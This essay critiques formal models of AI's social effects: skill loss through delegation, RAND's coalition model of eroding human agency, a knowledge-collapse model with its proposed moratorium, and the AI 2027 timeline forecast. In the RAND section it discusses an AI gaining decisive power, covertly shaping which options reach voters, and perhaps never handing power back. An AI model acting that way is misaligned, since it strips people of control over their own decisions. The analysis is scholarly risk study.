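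Cartwright (2002), in *The limits of causal order, from economics to physics*, lists 16 assumptions that this result requires. Two generations of workers, equal and fixed in size, each spend exactly two periods in the job market, and every job lasts one period. A worker meets at most one employer per period, and everybody has the same chance of meeting one, whether or not they had a job before. These assumptions help produce the result, whereas Galileo's smooth plane only removed distractions. Pissarides needed the chance of finding a job to depend on its own previous value, so he had employers decide how many jobs to offer in a way that created this dependence. In a later version, where the number of jobs could not create it, the way workers search for jobs had to.

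She thinks the problem comes from the concepts economists use. A physicist who knows the force on an object and its mass can deduce its acceleration, because force has exact relations to other concepts. "Skill" and "unemployment" are everyday concepts, and very little follows from them alone, so economists have to add enough structure to get a definite answer. They would like that structure not to affect the answer, but often it is what produces it.

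"Skill" and "delegation" are the same kind of concept, and the skill model's equations have to supply what the concepts lack. Treating everyone as identical is probably a simplification more like Galileo's frictionless plane, although the engineers report that it exaggerates the loss, because in their simulation some people keep their skills while others lose them. The factor D(1 − D) is different because it is partly responsible for making full dependence permanent in the model.

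Modelers have a good reply to Cartwright. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen (2009) argue in *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results* that a model is an aid to reasoning from assumptions to conclusions. People are bad at following several interacting processes in their heads, and equations let them do it reliably. If that is a model's purpose, objecting that its conclusions were already in its assumptions is like complaining that a calculator only gives the answer to the sum we typed in. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski observe that economists are fairly comfortable with using computers to work out the consequences of given assumptions, but much more suspicious of simulations meant to imitate an economy.

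In *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms*, Sugden notes that many modelers describe their work as "conceptual exploration". He prefers to think of models as credible worlds, but "conceptual exploration" fits the skill model better. Its equations show that the same AI can be harmless to a society that delegates little and ruinous to one that delegates more, which isn't obvious from the axioms.

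The reply that modeling is reasoning also requires the reasoning to be correct, and a recovery time of 2,000 units or a bifurcation in a linear system is a mistake. Correct reasoning doesn't make the premises true, either. The robustness analysis that Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni defend in *Economics as robustness analysis* (2007) can excuse a false assumption, but if the result doesn't hold when the assumption is changed, the assumption's falsity is a very good reason for criticism.

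To try this on the skill model, suppose people take back 15% of their delegated tasks in each unit of time, because they are dissatisfied, a law requires it, or they enjoy the work. This adds −0.15D to the second equation.

At K = 0.01, social pressure can no longer keep everyone dependent on a nearly useless AI, and D goes to 0 from every starting point. So the engineers' result, that dependence is stable however weak the AI is, came from an assumption built into their model.

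At K = 0.9, the trap remains. A society that already delegates nearly everything settles at D = 0.83, with skill at only about 0.005. If we also drop the first axiom, so that beginners can learn from teachers or books, skill settles at about 0.3. With both changes, people in the model can still lose most of a skill to a capable AI, but they keep some skill to build on rather than losing practically all of it.

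Another way to make such models less arbitrary is to derive their rules from a single aim, as Huang and Vishnoi (2026) do in *The Geometry of Learning Under AI Delegation*. In their model, delegation adjusts to how well the person and the AI perform, and skill grows with use and decays without it. Both rules come from reducing the expected error on the task. Even so, they find that adapting the use of AI to performance changes the long-run stability of human skill.

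This is an improvement because nobody has to pick a formula for delegation to keep D between 0 and 1. But Huang and Vishnoi also assume that skills fade when people don't use them, so their agreement with the engineers is not independent evidence that this happens. Studies of pilots and endoscopists are better evidence because they could have found that skills did not fade. Researchers could also measure the rate at which people take tasks back in workplaces where AI tools have been available for a few years and using them is optional.

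## RAND's model of lost human agency: an end state without a path to it

The models of lost skill use equations for how people learn, forget and delegate. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) start instead with the question of who can get a decision through, in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report that the American research institution RAND published in April 2026. They describe how AI could wear down "collective human agency", roughly people's capacity to decide things together. They propose three ways to measure the loss and identify an end state for it.

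Alvin Moon is a mathematician, and Benjamin Boudreaux studies AI policy. They use social choice theory, the study of how to combine voters' preferences into one decision. Their main concept is the decisive coalition, a group that gets its way whenever its members agree, no matter what everyone else wants.

### A committee of five

Suppose five people decide by majority vote. Any group of three or more is decisive, which makes 16 decisive coalitions. The ten groups of exactly three are minimal, because they stop being decisive if any member leaves.

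Moon and Boudreaux's three metrics are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and the composition of the minimal ones. The summary of their report gives no formulas for them. On the simplest reading, they are the number of decisive coalitions, the number of members a minimal one needs, and the number of minimal ones made up only of people.

They also describe three pathways by which AI reduces human agency. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power. In AI agenda control, AI systems influence which options reach the people who decide. Here is the committee before and after each one.

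| Committee | Decisive coalitions | Size of minimal ones | Minimal ones with only people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 16 | 3 | 10 of 10 |
| Three people, after two seats go | 4 | 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Five people and an AI with one vote | 22 | 4 | 5 of 15 |
| Five people, with an AI choosing the options | 16 | 3 | 10 of 10 |

The size of the minimal coalitions and the share of them made up only of people are useful metrics only together. When the AI gains a vote, the share falls from all to a third, while the size rises from 3 to 4. Judging by size alone, power would seem to be more widely spread. When two people leave instead, the size falls, but all the minimal coalitions are still entirely human.

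The model leaves out agenda control, though it could be the most powerful pathway. Suppose the committee can fund a school, a clinic or a road. Two members rank them school, clinic, road. Two others rank them clinic, road, school, and the last member ranks them road, school, clinic. The school then beats the clinic 3–2, the clinic beats the road 4–1, and the road beats the school 3–2. An AI that chooses which two options go on the ballot can therefore get any result it wants without casting a vote.

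We could fix this by counting the AI as a member whose consent every option needs. Each minimal coalition would then consist of the AI and three people. But we would have to know that the AI is filtering the options, and in the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux worries that such filtering would be "practically invisible".

The metrics also don't measure whose wishes an AI's vote follows. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes treating AI systems as social choice functions (rules that turn people's preferences into decisions) and giving people collective control over choices made during the systems' development. An AI member that followed a vote among a million citizens would count the same in the table as one that followed a company's instructions.

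### What the end state is

Moon and Boudreaux define the end state of agency erosion as "a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices". The committee reaches this state if the AI keeps gaining votes while each person keeps one.

| AI's votes | Minimal coalitions with only people | Minimal coalitions with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | None |
| 1 | 5 | 10, with three people each |
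| 2 | 5 | 10, with two people each |
| 3 | 1 | 10, with two people each |
| 4 | 1 | 5, with one person each |
| 5 | 0 | 5, with one person each |
| 6 | 0 | 1, the AI alone |

With six votes the AI wins every ballot, so the decisive coalitions are exactly those that contain it. But with five votes people already can't pass anything without the AI, even unanimously, so they lose the power to act on their own before the end state.

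The summary recommends the metrics for detecting "nonlinear acceleration". In this table the AI gains one vote per row, but the number of coalitions with only people goes 10, 5, 5, 1, 1, 0, 0. The drops come from the arithmetic of majorities, so a sudden drop in the metric doesn't show that AI is gaining power faster.

The definition also doesn't specify who is in the single coalition. It fits both a country with a human dictator and a jury that must be unanimous, where the only decisive coalition is all twelve jurors. The end state is alarming only when combined with the metric for composition.

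### Whether Arrow's theorem could supply it

The summary attributes the end state to "the mathematical structure of the model" without specifying any axioms. We can get such a state with hardly any axioms by listing every possible arrangement of decisive coalitions, since some arrangements have a single smallest coalition, but this shows only that the end state is conceivable.

A theorem like Kenneth Arrow's would be much stronger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), it concerns which procedures can turn people's preferences into one collective ranking of the options. For a finite group with at least three options, Arrow required a procedure to meet four conditions.

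1. The procedure works whatever preferences people have.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
3. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how its members rank those two.
4. The group's ranking is complete and consistent, so if it puts x above y and y above z, it puts x above z.

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship meets all of them. The main step is to show that a coalition with power over one choice also has power over others. Suppose a coalition can get the school ranked above the clinic even when everyone else disagrees. Now suppose its members rank the school first, the clinic second and the road third, while everyone else puts the clinic first. The group ranks the school above the clinic because of the coalition, and the clinic above the road because everybody does, so it must rank the school above the road. Since the others could have ranked the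 school and the road either way, the coalition controls that choice too. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016) uses a similar step for procedures that combine several agents' beliefs, and there too a decisive coalition with one member is a dictator.

Arguments like this show that the decisive coalitions form what mathematicians call an ultrafilter. Any group that contains a decisive coalition is decisive, the overlap of two decisive coalitions is decisive, and whenever we split the voters into two camps, exactly one is decisive. By repeatedly taking overlaps, we reach a smallest decisive coalition contained in all the others. If it included both Ana and Ben, we could split Ana from everybody else. Then either Ana would be decisive alone, or the overlap of the other camp with the smallest coalition would be decisive without her. Both cases give a smaller decisive coalition, which is impossible,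 so the smallest one has only one member.

The first two properties alone guarantee a single minimal coalition, which can have any number of members. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that we get such a coalition, each of whose members has a veto, if we keep Arrow's other conditions but let the group be inconsistent about which options it considers equally good.

But a theorem of this kind would apply even without AI, so any society that met Arrow's conditions would already have a dictator, and AI would have no collective agency left to erode. The committee of five has no dictator because majority voting violates the fourth condition, as the cycle of school, clinic and road showed. To bring the committee to the end state, AI would have to change how the committee makes decisions, and whether it will do that is a question about institutions. A society also doesn't have to meet all the conditions.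 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, most social choice theorists now study the trade-offs between such requirements and what becomes possible when they relax some of them.

### An ordering is not a law of motion

The rows of the second table run from no AI power to complete AI power, but the table doesn't describe how the committee moves from one row to the next. Suppose that each year the AI gains a vote with probability 0.3 and loses one with probability 0.1, always keeping between zero and six votes. In the long run, it holds all six about two-thirds of the time. If we swap the two probabilities, it holds all six less than 0.1% of the time. The coalitions, metrics and end state are the same in both cases, but the end state behaves like an attractor only when gains are more likely than losses.

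Even if the end state is permanent, the time to reach it depends on whether the AI is more likely to gain or lose votes. Suppose the AI never loses a vote once it has six, which makes six votes an absorbing state. Starting from zero, it reaches six after 27.5 years on average if gains are more likely, and after about 5,430 years if losses are. Both committees have a terminal state, but the problem is urgent only in the first.

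Boudreaux told RAND that he and Moon added AI to decision-making groups and modeled "little perturbations" to see what happened. Giving the AI one more vote is such a perturbation. The model shows how the extra vote changes the coalitions, but not why the AI would get it. Boudreaux does explain in words that each decision to delegate can be sensible while thousands or millions of them leave nobody really deciding anything. This is a plausible account of why AI might gain votes, but it doesn't explain why people wouldn't take some back when delegation went badly. Neither the summary nor the interview gives a rate for any of the pathways.

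The summary also treats the end state as the "point of irreversibility" and proposes monitoring the distance to it. In a model with a threshold, the point of irreversibility comes before the end state. In the opening section's equation, for example, people with 39% of the influence are far from zero but already past the threshold. Someone measuring only the distance to zero might well find that figure reassuring.

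### What supports the talk of irreversibility

Moon and Boudreaux take the idea that people can't recover beyond a certain threshold from "several theories", not from the coalition model. Their own wording is more cautious: shifts in power "could become irreversible". *The Washington Stand*, published by the Christian advocacy group Family Research Council, dropped this caution in *When the Machine Decides* (2026), which presents permanent erosion as "RAND's most sobering finding".

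In the interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons the end state would be hard to leave. AIs would have to choose to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AIs from so many institutions would be costly and complex.

Only the reason about AIs' choices can be expressed in terms of coalitions. If the AI is decisive for all choices, it also decides whether to change the voting rules, so people cannot change them by voting. But whether the AI would change them depends on what it wants, and a list of coalitions doesn't include anyone's preferences.

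In one extension of the model in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025), a dictator can open up the vote to an oligarchy or to everyone. Each voter's utility is a weighted sum of their share of what the rulers extract and a benefit from participation. That benefit is based on Condorcet's jury model, in which a majority of fairly reliable voters is right more often than any one of them.

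Suppose each voter is right 60% of the time and the benefit from participation is the chance that the group is right. In a very large democracy that chance is close to 100%. A dictator who opened up the vote would lose all the spoils but gain about 40 percentage points of accuracy. If the spoils have a weight below about 0.29, the dictator would be better off, so even a selfish dictator might leave the end state voluntarily.

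An AI might not have this motive. If an AI that is right 95% of the time shares power equally with two people who are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right only about 82% of the time. An AI with much better judgment than people would not become more accurate by consulting them this way, so its reason to return power would have to come from the goals its developers gave it.

Real dictatorships have sometimes voted to end themselves. In 1976, the parliament Franco left behind in Spain approved the reform that led to free elections. But Spain's rulers depended on workers who could strike and officials who could refuse orders, and the worry is that AI removes this dependence.

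Knowing which coalitions are decisive doesn't tell us whether people have lost skills or how hard it would be to remove the AI. Two committees can have identical decisive coalitions even if only one still has staff who know the work. Evidence about whether the loss of agency is permanent therefore has to come from studies of skill and from models with explicit dynamics. In the models in the previous section, permanent loss depended on doubtful assumptions about how people learn.

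### Which recommendations need the end state

None of the four recommendations depends on the end state, and the definitions are useful without it. For example, a city could ask each year how many of the previous year's planning decisions its officials could have made without an AI system's agreement.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend evaluations that measure when AI systems remove people from decisive coalitions, influence outcomes or shape the options. The case for these evaluations only requires that people care who decides. Moon and Boudreaux also want policymakers to consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. Part of their case is legitimacy, and citizens could reasonably want people to decide about war even if every delegation were easy to undo. But the part about reversibility needs evidence that delegation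 is hard to undo.

The RAND paper suggests that bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, could include the composition of coalitions in their measurements of AI risk. *The Washington Stand* wrongly reported that RAND "specifically recommends" that the agency set enforceable minimum thresholds.

Their third recommendation is to track the composition of coalitions over many years. A record of gains and losses would help researchers estimate how likely each is, and the model lacks these estimates. Only the proposal to use the record to measure distance from irreversibility depends on the end state.

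Finally, organizations should assess whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to. This matters only if recovery might be difficult, but it seems the most valuable of the four because it would show whether recovery is difficult, as claims of irreversibility assume.

Boudreaux told RAND that the team is now developing "agency audits" for new AI models. He suggests watching how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. The override rate is hard to interpret because it falls both when the AI improves and when people stop checking. An audit could tell these apart by including a few recommendations known to be wrong, without telling staff, and counting how many they catch.

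## The knowledge-collapse model and the policy drawn from it

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, February 2026) models how a society's shared knowledge changes over time and where it ends up, whereas Moon and Boudreaux describe only an end state. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar argue that if AI gives people very accurate personal advice, society could eventually lose all its general knowledge. Based on the model, they propose limiting the accuracy of such advice, if necessary after a temporary ban.

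Daron Acemoglu shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics for work on institutions, and the paper attracted a lot of attention. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reports that people on social media soon claimed AI was mathematically guaranteed to destroy human knowledge. The model's result holds only under certain conditions.

### Two kinds of knowledge from one effort

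A doctor needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge, such as this patient's symptoms. In the model, each person guesses two numbers. One is the same for everyone and stands for general knowledge, and the other describes the person's own situation.

A guess is good enough if it falls within one unit of the truth. The chance of this is p(z) = 2Φ(√z) − 1, where Φ is the normal distribution function and z is the precision of the person's information (one divided by its variance). The chance is 52% at a precision of 0.5, 68% at 1 and 95% at 4. Let X be the precision of general knowledge and Y the precision of what a person knows about their own case. In the simplest version, a decision is worth something only if both guesses are good:

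value = p(X) × p(Y) − cost of effort

Knowledge of one's own case comes from three sources:

Y = b + ke + A

Here b is what people know without trying, e is their effort, k is how much effort teaches them, and A is the accuracy of the AI's advice. People choose the effort at which a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

p(X) × k × p′(Y) = e^(1/ε)

The left side is the reward for slightly more effort, where p′ is the slope of p. The elasticity of effort, ε, measures how strongly effort responds to that reward. Better advice raises Y, and p is flatter at higher Y, so better advice reduces the reward. More general knowledge increases the reward.

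Effort also has a public by-product. An engineer who tracks down a rare bug learns something that would help others if she wrote it up, but she gains almost nothing from that herself, so nobody takes it into account. The stock of general knowledge then follows

X(next) = 1 / [v + 1/(X + Ne)]

where N grows with the size of the community that pools its knowledge, and v measures how fast the world changes. People add Ne to the stock, and then part of the total goes out of date. If v = 1 and everyone stopped learning, X would fall from 1 to 1/2, then 1/3, and reach 1/10 after nine periods.

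This closes the loop. Better advice reduces effort, which reduces general knowledge, which makes effort less rewarding still.

### Why the elasticity has to exceed 4

At X = 0 effort brings no reward, so nobody makes any and X stays at 0. Whether a society that still has some knowledge can fall to this state depends on ε. When X is very small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X^(ε/2). If X halves, the effort needed falls to a quarter of its previous level. With ε = 5 the effort people choose falls further, to 18%, and knowledge keeps shrinking. With ε = 2 it falls only to half, and knowledge recovers.

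Collapse is an attractor only if the elasticity ε is above 4. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% cut in the reward for learning makes people learn 34% less, which is a very strong response. Below 4, more accurate advice still reduces general knowledge, but no finite accuracy brings it to zero.

The critical elasticity of 4 depends on the model's functional forms. If a fixed fraction of knowledge went out of date each period, as in a simplified version by Kallel and El Louadi, the effort needed would be proportional to X, and an elasticity above 2 would be enough for collapse. The existence of a critical elasticity is therefore better supported than its value.

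### The accuracy that is best for people

The table shows the model with invented numbers: ε = 5, b = 0.5, k = 3, N = 1,000 and v = 1. At these values X cannot exceed 1. The third column gives the threshold, the stock below which knowledge gradually disappears.

| Accuracy of advice, A | General knowledge in the long run | Threshold | Long-run welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | below 0.000001 | 0.38 |
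| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.0002 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.004 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| 1.15 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| above 1.18 | 0 | none | 0 |

As A rises, the good state and the threshold move closer together. They meet at about 0.24 when A reaches 1.18, and above that value every society loses its knowledge. The same kind of bifurcation occurs in the critical-mass version of the social model and in Stommel's ocean model.

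Welfare is the value of the average person's decisions minus the burden of effort. Slightly better advice directly raises welfare by p(X) × p′(Y) and lowers it by p(Y) times the resulting fall in p(X). Welfare is highest where these two effects are equal, at an accuracy of about 0.8 in this example. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that welfare has a single peak whenever people start with a modest amount of knowledge about their own case. The peak can be at zero accuracy, in which case any AI advice makes people worse off in the long run.

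With ε = 2 and the other numbers unchanged, X is still 0.98 at A = 1.18. It falls to 0.37 at A = 5, where the advice alone gives people a 98% chance of judging their own case correctly. Even so, welfare goes to zero as advice becomes perfect. The argument for limiting accuracy therefore depends on several other assumptions, but not on a collapse.

### Which assumptions produce the collapse

The most important assumption is that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, though Acemoglu and colleagues let general knowledge have some value by itself. If advice had even a tiny value for people with no general knowledge, they would still have a reason to learn about their own case at X = 0. They would produce some general knowledge as a by-product, so zero would no longer be a fixed point. The assumption is too strong for much of the advice people get. For example, a patient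 can benefit from the right pill without knowing any pharmacology.

The welfare result depends on it too. In the example above, if advice alone provided about half the value of a fully informed decision, people with perfect advice and no general knowledge would be about as well off as people without AI.

General knowledge also has to go out of date, because the stock can never fall if v = 0. The paper's examples of general medical knowledge include anatomy, which changes very little, and diseases and treatments, which change more. A more realistic model would have some knowledge that lasts.

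In the basic model, AI adds nothing to general knowledge. In one extension, AI produces some general knowledge independently, which adds a constant s to X + Ne. Zero is then no longer a fixed point, and the lowest possible stock of general knowledge is positive. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that their main results carry over. Their erosion result does, because better advice still lowers the stock, but complete collapse no longer occurs.

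Kallel and El Louadi assume that AI's contribution to general knowledge grows with its accuracy, so general knowledge could increase as AI improves. Their example is AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are now shared scientific knowledge. They also suggest that AI could help people share what they learn, for instance by turning a doctor's difficult case into a publishable report.

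In another extension, AI makes the pooling of knowledge more efficient. General knowledge still vanishes as advice becomes perfect, unless pooling improves fast enough. At ε = 5, each extra unit of accuracy would have to improve pooling about twelvefold. A further extension weakens the link between private effort and public contribution. If halving effort reduced the public contribution by only 29%, collapse would require an elasticity above 8.

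The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a policy summary from the authors' institute at MIT, says that knowledge erodes but survives where learning is "sticky", as in professions with mandatory training. The paper attributes this to a lower elasticity. But a compulsory minimum of learning is a stronger safeguard than a lower elasticity, because it keeps e above zero whatever the reward and so removes the collapse state at any elasticity.

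Finally, the accuracy of AI advice, A, is constant in the model, so it doesn't fall when the stock of knowledge does, although Acemoglu and colleagues write that AI models need knowledge produced by people. The equations therefore don't predict the decline of AI advice, which Kallel and El Louadi describe as part of the downward spiral and call the model's most distinctive prediction. Adding that decline would slow the spiral, because people with worse advice have more reason to learn.

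Suppose that AI's accuracy is 5X, so that it is proportional to general knowledge. With the numbers from the table, general knowledge then settles at about 0.24, whereas a constant accuracy of 5 would destroy it. Welfare would still be lower than without AI, at 0.30 compared with 0.38.

The claim that good advice can erode shared knowledge holds up fairly well in this robustness analysis, but the claim that knowledge can vanish depends on all of these assumptions.

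### Robbins's grandmothers

The humanities scholar Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is the same kind of person, who lives for one period and learns only for private gain. Real societies have overlapping generations. She cites research by the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes and colleagues on women past childbearing age, who make up about a third of adult women in every population studied and continue to provide for others. Robbins argues that older experts similarly maintain and pass on knowledge for reasons that AI advice doesn't affect, and that including them would change the paper's stability results.

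She is right about the mathematics. As she notes, a contribution that never depends on private rewards is the same as the constant s in the extension above. It doesn't have to be large. At A = 1.5, where the model with the table's numbers collapses, experts who supplied about 0.1% of everyone's combined pre-AI contribution would keep X at 0.31, and 1% would keep it at 0.65. If they supplied only a hundred-thousandth, knowledge would still drop suddenly near A = 1.18, but to about 0.05 instead of zero.

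But overlapping generations alone don't produce this result. Today's experts learned when they were young, partly for the private rewards that AI would reduce. If older experts contribute in proportion to what they learned in their youth, their contribution disappears along with young people's effort, and zero is still an attractor when ε is above 4. Such experts only make the community more productive. If they double the contribution from each generation's learning, the collapse threshold rises from 1.18 to 1.36.

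So Robbins's argument needs experts whose training also doesn't depend on private rewards. Evidence about grandmothers who gather food can't show that such experts will exist in medicine or engineering, although publicly funded training could help create them.

A milder version of her objection is more convincing. Elasticity varies between people, and if some group's is below 4, its members' effort shrinks slowly enough near X = 0 to stop knowledge from vanishing. The trap at zero therefore requires nearly everyone to be extremely sensitive to rewards. Kallel and El Louadi also criticize the use of a single elasticity, arguing that doctors and lawyers have licenses and reputations to protect and won't stop learning just because a machine answers well.

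### Models with other feedbacks

In April, Acemoglu and Ozdaglar returned to the subject with two other colleagues in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The paper models people who repeatedly average their own beliefs with those of others they trust, while an AI system averages everyone's beliefs and feeds the result back to them. These people don't choose how much to learn, so the model can't be used to test the mechanism behind knowledge collapse.

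The April model complicates the recommendation to pool human knowledge better. In the February model, better pooling always raises welfare, and Kallel and El Louadi consider this the safest lesson to draw from that model. In the April model, the result depends on what kind of AI system does the pooling and how quickly it retrains. If one global system retrains quickly on beliefs it has already influenced, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning across the range of societies considered. If it retrains slowly, some weightings do. Local systems that each cover a particular topic improve learning even when they retrain quickly, and replacing them with one global system makes people worse informed on at least one topic.

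*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) comes closer to testing the mechanism. In its setup, people can ask a language model or make the effort to find something out themselves, and later models learn from what people write. The paper builds on Rogers' paradox, a result from the study of cultural evolution. Copying takes little effort, so it spreads until copying and finding out are equally worthwhile, which leaves the population no better off than if nobody had copied.

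For example, if the effort of finding out a fact equals a fifth of the value of a right answer, people rely on the model until it is right only 80% of the time. If a tenth of all facts change in each generation, Le's equation implies that people must newly supply about 29% of the facts each time to keep the model that accurate, even if it copies the rest perfectly.

Knowledge doesn't collapse here because people have more reason to find things out for themselves when the AI gets worse. In the February model, by contrast, people with less general knowledge have less reason to learn. Both effects seem realistic. Someone who doubts an AI's answer about a train time can look it up, but someone who never learned any chemistry may not know how to begin checking an answer about a drug. Whether knowledge collapses depends partly on which situation is more common.

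In Le's experiments, simple language models trained on their own output lost four-fifths of their rare words in twelve generations. When 10% of each generation's training text was fresh human writing, they kept about half of those words. This supports the idea that models need new knowledge from people, but it is no evidence about whether people will stop supplying it.

### Evidence from Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

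The most relevant evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Kallel and El Louadi report that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar sites and to regions where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite a study of Wikipedia that found people read and wrote less on topics where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

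These findings support one step of the mechanism, that people share less in public when AI can answer them privately. They don't show that people learn less, because programmers may be working through the same problems in private chats or company documents. Some may also have moved on to harder problems, and some of that work may become public. The findings also don't show that the stock of general knowledge is shrinking, since fewer questions could still keep it up to date.

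*Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that handing mental work to AI can slow the learning of skills and make existing skills decay, depending on how people use it. This evidence is about individual learning and doesn't show whether public knowledge declines as a result.

We can learn even less about collapse from this evidence. Even if the fall on Stack Overflow did measure effort, the elasticity would be above 4 only if ChatGPT had reduced the reward for posting a question by less than 7%. If it halved the reward, the elasticity would be only about 0.4. A 90% drop in questions over a longer period would imply an elasticity above 4 for any cut in the reward below 44%. Nobody has measured the reward, so the number of questions can't show whether the elasticity is above 4.

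Kallel and El Louadi propose to study what happens as AI tools reach different firms at different times. This is a good idea, but they define elasticity as how much effort responds to AI accuracy, while the critical value of 4 applies to how much effort responds to rewards. The two can differ greatly. In the example with ε = 2, effort falls by more than 99% as A rises from 0 to 5, yet knowledge doesn't collapse. Researchers who saw people stop making an effort after adopting AI might wrongly conclude that collapse was near unless they also measured how much the reward had changed.

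### A moratorium, then a cap

Acemoglu and colleagues consider a regulator who can add random noise to the AI's advice, which they call garbling. They prove that when ε is above 4, the following policy achieves the highest long-run welfare among policies that eventually settle on a constant level of noise.

1. Suppress AI advice completely until general knowledge has passed the threshold.
2. Then allow it permanently, but only up to the accuracy that maximizes welfare.

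The moratorium helps only if general knowledge has already fallen below the threshold that applies under the cap. With a large enough initial stock, according to the paper, this first phase "becomes unnecessary". In the table's example, the best accuracy is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.004. If general knowledge started at 0.99, people could stop learning entirely for almost 250 periods before a moratorium was needed. Other numbers would give a shorter time, but nobody has estimated the right ones. If ε is below 4, there is no trap to escape, so the moratorium has no purpose, although a cap could still raise welfare.

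The proof also leaves out the welfare lost during the moratorium, because it ranks policies by average welfare over an infinite future. Even a thousand-year ban would not lower that average. In the example, a society with plenty of general knowledge would have welfare of 0.38 during the ban, compared with 0.48 under the cap. If the AI gave medical advice, some of that loss would be in people's health.

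The cap carries a different risk, because a regulator could mistakenly set it above the accuracy at which knowledge collapses. In very large communities, the best accuracy approaches a fraction 1/(1 + 1/ε) of that collapse point, which is 83% when ε = 5. In that case, a regulator who overestimated the collapse point by more than 20% would set the cap above the true collapse point. Very little is known about ε, so errors of that size seem likely.

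Kallel and El Louadi add that no developer wants to make its product worse, and that countries would struggle to agree on a limit and check one another's compliance. They see more promise in rules for particular sectors and in support for universities, open repositories and professional bodies. Robbins makes the same complaint about garbling, writing that humans "did not solve the provisioning problem by garbling the food supply".

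### Whether the model is a chameleon

In 2014 Paul Pfleiderer, a finance professor at Stanford, called a theoretical model a "chameleon" if people present its conclusions as relevant to policy but, when its assumptions are questioned, defend it as mere theory that nobody should expect to be realistic. Pfleiderer accepted models that only explore ideas, but he thought anyone applying a model to the world should first check its assumptions against what we already know, and discard the model if they fail.

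The February paper mostly doesn't fit. Acemoglu and colleagues describe their analysis as "purely theoretical", state the conditions for collapse and weaken several assumptions themselves. They also say researchers need to measure the effects before anyone can judge AI's overall impact on welfare. All this was in the paper from the start, so they weren't backing down in response to criticism. They claim that their results "naturally motivate" regulation, but theorists can reasonably point out what would follow if their assumptions held.

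The Stone Center's policy summary claims more than the paper supports. It does call the model theoretical, describe the evidence from Stack Overflow and Wikipedia as "suggestive", and explain that sticky learning and AI-generated knowledge make collapse less likely. But it also says that, in general, the analysis shows "a two-phase policy is necessary". This is wrong, because the paper says the moratorium can be unnecessary. The summary also doesn't mention the critical elasticity, or that the ranking of policies leaves out the costs of the moratorium. A policymaker who read only the summary could think economists had established the need for a moratorium.

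The label would fit fully if the authors answered objections to the ban by saying that the model was only theoretical, but the published paper and summary contain no such reply. For now the problem is an overstatement. The Stone Center could correct it by adding that a moratorium makes sense only if effort is extremely elastic and knowledge has already fallen below the threshold, and that nobody has shown that either condition holds.

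## The AI 2027 timeline model: a stylized forecast set against events

The periods in the knowledge-collapse model could be years or generations, so nothing that happens in a particular year can count against it. The model behind the *AI 2027* scenario, by contrast, gives dates. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published the scenario in April 2025 with five research appendices. In the story, AI systems become superintelligent in 2027, and humanity then either dies out or survives, depending on what governments do. One of the appendices, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when AI will take over the programming work at the leading AI company, the event that sets off everything else in the story.

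### From task length to a superhuman coder

The milestone in the AI 2027 timeline model is the "superhuman coder". A company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of it as it has research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best of those engineers.

To forecast it, they used the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The first of their two methods works as follows.

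1. Start in March 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, METR's figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.
2. Assume that the horizon takes 4.5 months to double. METR had found about 7 months since 2019 but only 3.5 since 2024.
3. Choose how the doubling time changes. Lifland gave 45% to no change, 45% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, and 10% to each taking 10% more. Jurkovic chose 50%, 40% and 10%.
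4. Find when the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland's central guess was ten years of work and Jurkovic's was a month and a half.
5. Add about 4 months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, and subtract about 1 because companies have better models than they have released.
6. Shorten the wait because AI speeds up AI research. Lifland had the pace rising from 1.1 times normal to 8.5 times.

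A computer ran the calculation many times, drawing most of the numbers at random from ranges. The second method starts from the date when AI matches the best people on a set of research tasks called RE-Bench, then adds guesses for how long AI will take to handle larger codebases, vaguer instructions and so on. Lifland trusted this method more, though it also relies on time horizons. Most of the argument since has been about the first method.

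### Why the curve reaches infinity

Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time. The second takes 3.6 months, the third 3.24, and the first n together take

4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 40 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

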